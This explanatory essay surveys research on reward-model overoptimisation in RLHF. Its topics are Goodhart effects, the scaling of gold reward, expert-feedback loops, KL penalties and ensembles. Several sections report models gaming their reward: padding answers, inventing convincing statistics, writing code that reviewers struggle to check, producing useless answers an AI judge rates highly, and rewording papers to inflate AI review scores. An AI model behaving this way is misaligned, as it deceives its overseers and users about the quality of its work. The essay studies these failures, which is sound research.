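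El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out how selective a developer could safely be in a similar case, where true values lie between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law. As a rough guide, the developer could safely narrow the candidates no further than the top 49% if the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, or the top 14% if the correlation is 0.99. Training a policy is usually far more selective than that.

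A limit on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem, because a policy can raise its average score a lot by changing its behaviour very rarely. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, suppose the policy learns to write a plan with a proxy score above a million in one of every 100,000 attempts. This adds at least 10 points to its average score but produces a divergence of only about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the incentive, but a cap can introduce its own errors if some work really is exceptionally valuable.

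Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 outputs from a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They searched separately for text with extremely high scores and found nothing dramatic. This is mildly reassuring, but 16,000 samples can't reveal an error that occurs once in a million outputs, and a policy in training may produce many millions.

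### When the errors depend on the work

If real reward models have light tails, something else must explain why gold rewards fall in experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value. In an example adapted from theirs, a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad plans, but its errors on mediocre ones, with true values between −1 and 1, have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none of them are heavy-tailed. Yet a plan that scores 6 is almost always a mediocre one with a large positive error, because only about one plan in a billion deserves a 6. As the developer searches through more plans, the true value of the highest-scoring one levels off at about 1.

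Selecting for a high score can produce results that are worse than mediocre. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, and selection drives the true value to its minimum. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the true value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. These cases show only that such outcomes are possible, but the pattern is plausible for research plans. A worthless plan can promise anything, while an honest one has to admit that a method may fail or that a dataset is too small.

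These errors probably arise on outputs unlike the rated ones, as with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. Wang and colleagues argue that superficial signs of quality dominate the score on such outputs, and Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that adding length always improves an answer, and a policy can keep adding words well after they stop helping.

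### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured this decline in 2022. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and they optimised against each one both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula:

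KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. The gold reward, measured as a gain over the starting policy, followed two curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the data and differ between the two methods. α describes the initial gain from optimisation, and β how quickly that gain wears off.

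To find the peak for best-of-n, set the slope of the curve to zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and the peak gain is α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and the peak gain is β·exp(α/β − 1)

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 in best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, twice the distance of the peak. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently, and its gain reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak.

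One riddle from the experiment shows how the gold score can fall as the proxy score rises. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, which is correct. Out of 100, it ranked an answer about a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and the curves show averages over many questions.

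Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. That threshold is probably lower for today's models, since the judge of philosophical critiques improved a lot with only a few hundred ratings.

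The same kind of decline occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted those results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Ye and Benton saw over-optimisation with expert-graded research plans.

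To find the peak, a developer has to fit α and β to gold scores from a similar set-up. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a firm limit on optimisation. Their claim seems too strong for a narrow task where gold scores are available, since Gao and colleagues did predict results beyond their data. It is more convincing for a new field or a much more capable policy. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may fail for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which theirs could not.

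### How much more ratings can help

The 2022 curves don't show how the peak depends on the number of ratings, and experts' ratings are the expensive part. Aouad and colleagues published an answer in September 2026. In their model, the expected gain in gold reward over the starting policy, Δ, has a ceiling:

Δ ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible responses, which sets the units.
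- K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the developer allows.
- M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.
- p is the probability that any given response is a suitable answer to a new prompt. A higher p means that ratings collected for one prompt are more useful for others.

The "min" means the smaller of the two quantities is the upper limit. If that is K, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use everything in the ratings, and if it is the logarithm, the ratings don't contain enough information to justify moving further.

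The proof has a part for each quantity, and both assume that gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. For the divergence, start with a policy that chooses responses without any information about their reward, so its expected gain is zero. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by a KL divergence of at most K. Applied to the gold reward, it gives, for any positive number t,

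Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises the right-hand side and gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). Since d = √K, this bound is proportional to d, which matches the initial straight-line rise in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve.

In the ratings, M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. On a new prompt, only about 2pM of the rated responses are suitable answers. Even someone who knew the exact gold reward of each one could do no better than pick the best. The expected maximum of 2pM normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), and the extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

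Suppose p is 0.01 and a developer has 300,000 comparisons. Then 2pM is 6,000, its logarithm is about 8.7, and the ceiling is 4.17σ. With 3 million comparisons, the logarithm is about 11.0 and the ceiling is 4.69σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by just 12%, and only if the developer lets the divergence rise above 8.7. Doubling the original ceiling would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

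A ceiling doesn't show how close a real system gets to it, and extra ratings can still help by making a poor reward model more accurate. But Aouad and colleagues also construct a method whose gain grows at the same rate as the ceiling, so the slow growth comes from the problem as they define it, not just from a loose bound.

They tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

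The experiment clearly supports diminishing returns but supports the exact formula less strongly. A curve based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation. The test favoured the square root for the larger proxies but couldn't separate the two curves for the smallest. Each curve had two adjustable constants, so the experiment tested the shape of the growth, not the height of the ceiling. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, at about 95% to 96%.

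The team selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and left policy training and human preferences to later work. Their theory also assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. The 12% figure therefore doesn't apply when experts rate a policy's current outputs, because earlier ratings helped to select those outputs. This is one reason a few new ratings may be more useful than many old ones.

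### A legal model that stopped answering

A proxy score can also diverge from the true reward during ordinary training. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately used a bad proxy, which added up the number of case citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, and gave no credit for being right. They also tracked a true reward based on an answer key, which gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

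During training, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, but the true reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.04, because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero. A developer who watched only the average true reward would have missed that the model had become almost useless.

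Most of the drop came from missing answers. Before training, 90% of the responses ended with a proper "yes" or "no", and afterwards only 10.9% did. The average response grew from 107 words to 193. Sahoo and Shenk had limited responses to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked for the answer at the end. The proxy gave longer responses higher scores up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, so the model used up the available length and probably reached the limit before answering. The model may also have learned to avoid committing itself. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a test with a higher limit would.

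The model may not have become worse at law. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training, but this is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, it answered five and got one right.

This is a cruder failure than the one Gao and colleagues studied. Nobody trained the proxy on expert ratings, it had little connection with correctness to begin with, and the result comes from a single training run. Still, a reward model that had learned to favour citations and formal prose would push a policy in the same direction. The study also shows that a check on training needs to use something the proxy doesn't reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect answers that only looked expert, but it depended almost entirely on length, so it reached its maximum along with the proxy and stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

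### The gold reward is only another model

The legal questions had an answer key, but the gold reward behind the 2022 and 2026 curves was a model's output. The curves therefore measure only the prediction gap, not the judgement gap. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

The riddle shows how the gold reward can differ from the truth. When the proxy was used to select from 30,000 answers, the top one was about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given the correct answer, "A sponge". The gold reward had therefore recovered from the tornado answer and passed its earlier best, even though the policy had gone from a right answer to a wrong one.

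If the proxy copied the judge perfectly, it would always rise together with the gold reward, and these experiments would show no over-optimisation. But the judge's score is itself a true value plus an error, so the selection example applies to it too. If experts' errors are normal and independent of quality, selecting for their approval wastes some effort but still finds better work. If experts are occasionally very wrong, or most wrong about the worst work, selecting for their approval can make the work worse even while every curve in the experiment rises. Nobody has measured the tails of expert error in research. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead the people who rate it.

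## Running the training and catching drift with fresh expert feedback

A developer can't detect over-optimisation from the reward model's own scores, so experts have to grade the policy's latest outputs during training. The developer can also use their grades to find and correct the reward model's errors before continuing. Anthropic worked this way with human raters on an early chatbot, updating its reward models and policies about once a week, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

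Ye and Benton tested how few expert grades such a loop needs. Besides training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write experiment plans, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write thousand-word short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In both tasks the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. For the plans, a score of 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 that of a world-class one. The reward model, which did the everyday grading, was a copy of the policy's starting model, so it was much weaker than the expert.

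### Train, check, correct, resume

The basic loop has five steps:

1. Train the policy for 50 steps against the reward model's scores. For the plans, each step used 128 new plans, eight for each of 16 proposals.
2. Have the expert grade about 100 of the policy's latest outputs.
3. If the expert's average score has held up since the last check, go back to step 1. If it has fallen by more than one standard deviation, stop.
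4. Collect the expert's written feedback on new outputs from the current policy.
5. Use the feedback to update the reward model, then resume training.

Between two checks the policy writes 6,400 plans, of which the expert reads less than 2%. Even so, the five imaginary experts, reading ten plans a day each, would need two days per check, or 32 days for a run of 800 steps. When Ye and Benton improved the reward model by rewriting its instructions, they used most of the expert grades for these checks and for choosing between candidate instructions. The feedback used to write the instructions came from only five or ten graded examples at a time.

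A hundred grades is also a small sample. Suppose the scores of individual plans typically differ from the average by 10 points. The average of 100 scores then has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two checks has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. A check of this size will catch a collapse quickly, but it could miss a slow decline for several rounds.

Checking less often is risky because the decline can be sudden, especially with Haiku, and Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse. Its timing also varied between runs that differed only in their random numbers, so a developer can't find the safe number of steps once and reuse it.

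### How much of the possible gain the loop recovered

To compare methods, Ye and Benton used the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The expert gives all three scores. The best score is what the policy reached when trained directly on the expert's grades, which was 18 points above the starting score for plans and 39 points above it for stories. Recovering half the gap for plans would mean gaining 9 points. A method that recovers 100% has done as well as direct training, but its plans may still be imperfect.

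| Reward model | Plans: gap recovered | Stories: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, unimproved | 39% | 8% |
| Weak grader with rubrics | about 35%, with 30 times fewer expert grades | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on the expert's full written grading | 100%, with 10 times fewer | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer |

The weak grader in the first row had the same instructions as the expert and no other help. Haiku gained about 7 points from training on its own model's grades of its plans, so those grades were already partly accurate. Qwen gained only about 3 points on stories. Both figures depend on the expert's checks, which showed when to stop training.

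For the rubrics, a strong language model compared the expert's gradings with the weak grader's and wrote instructions to bring the two closer. This helped a lot with stories, but with plans the unimproved grader did at least as well. Rewriting the rubric again after the first update helped little in either task. Showing the grader a few complete examples of expert grading mostly failed too, although using a separate set for each story topic recovered about 35%.

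Fine-tuning changes the grader's parameters instead of its instructions. Ye and Benton trained the grader to reproduce the expert's whole written grading, from critique to score, and updated it on a fixed schedule without waiting for the expert's score to fall. For plans, the smaller version started with 3,000 gradings and added 1,500 after every 250 steps. It closed the whole gap, as did a version with twice as many gradings. The method needs a large first batch, because fine-tuning on a small number of gradings made the story grader match the expert less closely than before.

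The savings are measured in graded outputs, but the saving in expert time could be smaller. Direct training uses only the expert's score, so a human expert could skip the critique. If scoring a plan and writing a full critique takes five times as long as scoring it alone, a tenfold saving in grades is a twofold saving in time.

Choosing carefully what the experts read may not lead to further savings. When updating the weak grader's instructions, Ye and Benton tried picking the stories on which its scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method brought the grader closer to the expert than picking stories at random.

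### Critiques last longer than scores

The critiques were worth the effort, at least for stories. Ye and Benton also trained a reward model to predict only the expert's scores, using as many graded stories as the largest fine-tuned version. After every update, it matched the expert well at first, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. A version trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores, given the same number of stories.

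One plausible reason is that a score doesn't show what the expert was reacting to, so a model trained only on scores can easily learn to reward length instead of quality. This is less likely when the expert also writes a critique, for example praising the dialogue and criticising the ending.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar difference on general chatbot requests. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained only on the gold judge's scores reached 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with it. A 4-billion-parameter judge that was also trained on the gold judge's reasoning reached 85.9. Policies trained against the larger judge ended with falling scores from the gold judge, while those trained against the smaller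 one kept gaining. A developer who chose between the two judges by testing them on a fixed set of answers would therefore have picked the wrong one.

A fixed test can also hide the benefit of fresh feedback. Ye and Benton took the story reward models from three successive rounds and used each to train a new policy from the beginning. All three reward models matched the expert about equally well on the starting policy's stories. After several hundred training steps, the second- and third-round models matched the expert better than the first, which had been trained only on stories from the starting policy. Only the two later models recovered the whole gap. They had also been trained on more gradings in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the value of newer feedback from the value of more feedback.

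### Advantage correlation

Developers want to know whether a reward model is good enough before they use it in a training run. Ye and Benton estimated this with the *advantage correlation*. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the outputs for the same prompt. The advantage correlation measures how well the reward model's advantages match the expert's, averaged over prompts. It compares outputs only within a prompt, so a grader's preference for certain topics doesn't affect the result.

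The measure follows from a simplified picture of training. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes output y, and let A_P and A_E be the output's advantages according to the proxy and the expert. One small training step raises the probability of outputs the proxy likes and lowers that of the others, which changes the expert's average score:

Δπ(y) ≈ η · π(y) · A_P(y)

change in expert's average = Σ Δπ(y) · (expert's score for y) ≈ η · average of (A_P · A_E)

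Here η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The expert's advantage can replace the expert's score in the last expression because the proxy's advantages average zero. Dividing the average product of A_P and A_E by their standard deviations gives their correlation. If the correlation is positive, a small enough step should raise the expert's average score.

Suppose a policy writes four plans for a proposal, each with a probability of 25%.

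| Plan | Proxy score | Expert score | Proxy advantage | Expert advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 45 | +15 | −5 | −75 |
| B | 70 | 70 | +5 | +20 | +100 |
| C | 60 | 60 | −5 | +10 | −50 |
| D | 50 | 25 | −15 | −25 | +375 |

The products average 87.5. The standard deviations are 11.2 for the proxy and 17.0 for the expert, so the correlation is 87.5 / (11.2 × 17.0), or about 0.46. Training helps at first. By the time each plan is twice as likely as the one below it in the table, the expert's average score has risen from 50 to 52.3.

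But nearly all of the positive total comes from plan D, which both graders score low. Once the policy has mostly stopped writing D, further training moves it towards A, which the proxy scores highest but the expert scores below average. If the policy ends up writing only A, the proxy's average score will have risen from 65 to 80, and the expert's will have fallen to 45, lower than at the start.

Real training adds another problem because the policy also learns to write plans that weren't among the original four. Ye and Benton found that the advantage correlation fell as training went on, and that the expert's score sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. Their estimates of each step's effect were too high, mostly predicting gains even when the score was falling. They suspect this is because stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long, so the score falls faster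 than it rises.

The correlation is more useful for choosing between reward models made in similar ways, since those with a higher starting value usually led to better policies. Even for this, a clean measurement takes roughly 1,000 expert grades, which is 20 working days for the five imaginary experts.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers could use a KL penalty to protect the policy between checks because it takes no expert time, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies that had moved equally far from the starting point had about the same gold reward with or without a penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand, although they warn that this may depend heavily on the training settings. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't stop over-optimisation against judges that had learned only scores.

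Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got better results. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare its answers with reference answers. The trained model's answers won 44.2% of these comparisons without a penalty and 52.8% with one. Both runs used early stopping, so in this case the penalty improved results beyond what early stopping achieved alone.

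The penalty made a much larger difference when the team used a weak language model to judge answers to school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned to exploit the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%.

*Gradient regularisation*, a different safeguard, did better still in both experiments, with a preference rate of 59.2% and an accuracy of 67.8%. It steers training away from places where a small change in the policy's parameters would change the reward a lot. The idea is that a reward model's mistakes often form narrow peaks, where one odd turn of phrase earns a very high score, while real quality changes more gradually. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a mistake that forms a broad peak. A bias that runs through all the experts' ratings, such as a liking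 for confident prose, might well form such a peak.

A penalty can also hold back an improving policy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already making the policy exploit its reward less often. A strong penalty pulled the policy back towards its starting behaviour, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Some developers now leave the penalty out when a fixed rule can check the answer. Ye and Benton also used none in their story runs.

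Developers who do set a limit on divergence have little guidance on how high it should be. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but the right starting value depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges much further than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the gold reward collapsed only beyond a divergence of about 200, whereas choosing the best of 60,000 answers produces a divergence of about 10.

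### Averaging several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, then when one overrates a plan, the others may not. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a penalty when the scores differ.

The benefit depends on how far the models' errors are related. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express it as an effective number of independent judges. For J judges with equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ between those errors,

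effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four judges count as four independent judges if their errors are unrelated. In a test with real reward models, four counted as only about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1.8 independent ones. The judges may be somewhat more independent than this, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another model's scores, and that model's mistakes look like errors that all the judges share.

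They also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, written by a very small model. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single judge achieved on average. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were no better than the plain average. Averaging also reduced how much the winning answers' scores overstated their quality, so a developer can judge that quality more accurately even when averaging barely improves the choice.

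As with human reviewers, agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect such an error, so a developer also needs a known answer or an expert's grade.

### Stopping early and starting again

The loop uses expert grades to decide when to stop training early, but an automatic warning may help between checks. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave better results than training with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. One possible reason is that the penalty restrains the policy throughout training, even early on, when the reward model is still reliable.

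Wolf and colleagues show why it matters to stop in time. They ran four rounds of feedback with a small language model, using a larger reward model as the gold standard and collecting new comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. When they continued each round from the last policy, the policy became over-optimised early and never properly recovered, even with a newer reward model. Restarting from the original policy every round was the most reliable approach. Ye and Benton continued from the current policy and still recovered the whole gap for plans, so restarting isn't always necessary, but a developer should at least save earlier versions of the policy.

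The new rounds narrowed the difference between proxy and gold rewards, though the gains mostly levelled off after three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained after four. Training one reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was hardly better than using the latest one, although combining them helped more when the models were larger.

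Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also implies diminishing returns from adding rounds. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance and the constants stay the same, the extra gain grows with log k, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four.

### When the expert is wrong too

Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, so small differences between methods, such as 39% versus 35% for plans, may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between either figure and 100%.

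Using Opus as the expert is a more serious limit. Opus follows the same instructions every time, never gets tired, and writes a long critique whenever asked. Its scores for the same story had a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points. Human experts would disagree more, so each check would need more grades. Haiku may also imitate Opus, a model from the same company, more easily than it would imitate a person.

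Nobody ran the experiments that the policy planned, so the performance gap recovered measures only how much expert approval the policy gained. If the expert overrates confident prose, the score in the step 2 checks will rise as the policy writes more confidently. The problem won't appear in the step 4 critiques, and the step 5 update will train the same bias into the reward model. Better feedback can make this worse, because it lets the policy train for longer before anything appears to go wrong.

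This happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the policies trained against judges with access to the gold judge's reasoning improved slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold scores rose sharply. The researchers read the most successful policy's answers and found that it had learned to write answers that were useless to the person asking but led the gold judge to rate them highly. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against such answers, but the judge still rated them highly. The policy's answers also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public test of creative writing, where this 8-billion-parameter policy beat the comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger systems.

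A loop that stops only when the expert's score falls would have let this training continue. A sudden jump in the score should prompt as close a look as a fall. Somebody only had to read a few of the chatbot answers to see the problem, but a flaw in a research plan might take an expert hours to find, or might not show until somebody runs the experiment.

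## When the reviewers themselves approve wrong work

New expert feedback helps the reward model predict reviewers' judgements more accurately, but it doesn't correct the reviewers' own errors. Training can therefore still teach the AI system to produce wrong work that reviewers accept.

Suppose reviewers judge 100 experiment plans written before training and another 100 written after it, and half of the plans are sound both times.

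| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 50 | 50 |
| Sound plans that reviewers approve | 40 | 40 |
| Flawed plans that reviewers approve | 20 | 32 |
| Approval | 60% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong work that reviewers approve. Reviewers approved 20 of the 50 flawed plans before training and 32 after it. The overall approval rate rose by 12 percentage points, but the policy is no better at planning experiments. Approved plans became less trustworthy, because the share that are flawed rose from 33% to 44%.

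Let c be the share of plans that are sound, s the share of sound plans that reviewers approve, and f the false positive rate. Then

approval = c·s + (1 − c)·f

If reviewers approve 80% of sound plans and 40% of flawed ones before training, turning a flawed plan into a sound one raises its chance of approval by 40 points. Making the flawed plan look exactly like a sound one raises it by the same amount, so the policy will tend to learn whichever is easier. If reviewers can't tell sound plans from flawed ones at all, they approve both at the same rate, and the policy gains no approval by making its plans sound.

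### Reviewers with three to ten minutes

Wen and colleagues tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with answer keys to compare approval with the truth. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs to solve set problems.

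The team then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without telling them which version they were seeing. Thirty-five people experienced in this kind of reading had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's real judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgements. The prediction gap was therefore small, and most of the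 problem in programming was a judgement gap.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| False positive rate before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, a relative increase of about 60% in each. The paper's summary writes the percentage-point rises as percentages. The team calculated these rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions remained unsolved can't explain the rise.

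Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a reviewer wrote. Reviewers hadn't become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds, up from 540.

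As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Much of the reading result may come from faults in the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the work and found the faults when they examined its code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

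The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no way to check whether it was right. In terms of the formula, s was close to f. The policy received only a small part of each passage, because the code cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. It rated them insufficient for 86% to 88% of the examples.

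When the team repeated the original training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The policy couldn't find out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasion.

The team then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original experiment, the reward had risen while accuracy stayed near 50%.

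To see how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues removed the same text again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original run. Chandna and colleagues write that these faults account for all of the reward hacking in their simulation, which is more than this test supports.

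They also didn't have people judge the corrected model's answers. Only a new human study could show whether it became more convincing on the 28% of questions it still got wrong. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, or the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, which had the same fault. The programming experiment's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check. This is a less serious fault than hiding the passage, so the programming result is probably the better evidence.

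The original team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real reviewers don't have time to check long texts and training software often cuts inputs short. Hurried reviewers are realistic, but the study gave people the passage and gave the reward model none of it. The paper doesn't mention this difference.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens in ordinary RLHF with paid raters, and that the reported effects are probably too large.

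*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluators' top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In a test about describing products to shoppers, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. Liu and colleagues' chatbot policy, which learned to please an AI judge with useless answers, is a more recent example of the same problem.

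### AI reviewers against good human ones

AI reviewers can read a whole paper in minutes and don't get tired, so they might approve wrong work less often than people do. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 submissions to a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to review draft papers. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the review they had received as high or very high in quality.

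Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, judged which review of each paper was better. GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on which aspect of the review it was judging. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. An AI judge might favour AI writing, so King and Worthington also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to judge a sample. Dolan (2026) reported in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

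This is strong evidence that AI can now write very useful reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist noted that only an AI reviewer had questioned a contradiction in how a paper described a device's coating.

But a developer needs a reliable score, and a useful review doesn't guarantee one. The Harvard service asks its reviewers to help authors improve a draft and tells them not to focus on whether it meets a particular standard. King and Worthington didn't measure whether papers improved after authors followed the advice. Earlier comparisons they cite gave mixed results. At the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

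The Harvard papers were also written for human readers, whereas a policy in training learns to write for whoever scores it. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changing only the wording of papers raised AI reviewers' ratings by about one point out of ten. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a paper from a large machine-learning conference, reports the same weakness and argues that today's AI systems should not write reviews at all. Given the Harvard results, that goes too far for reviews meant as advice, but the objection is much stronger for reviews used as rewards.

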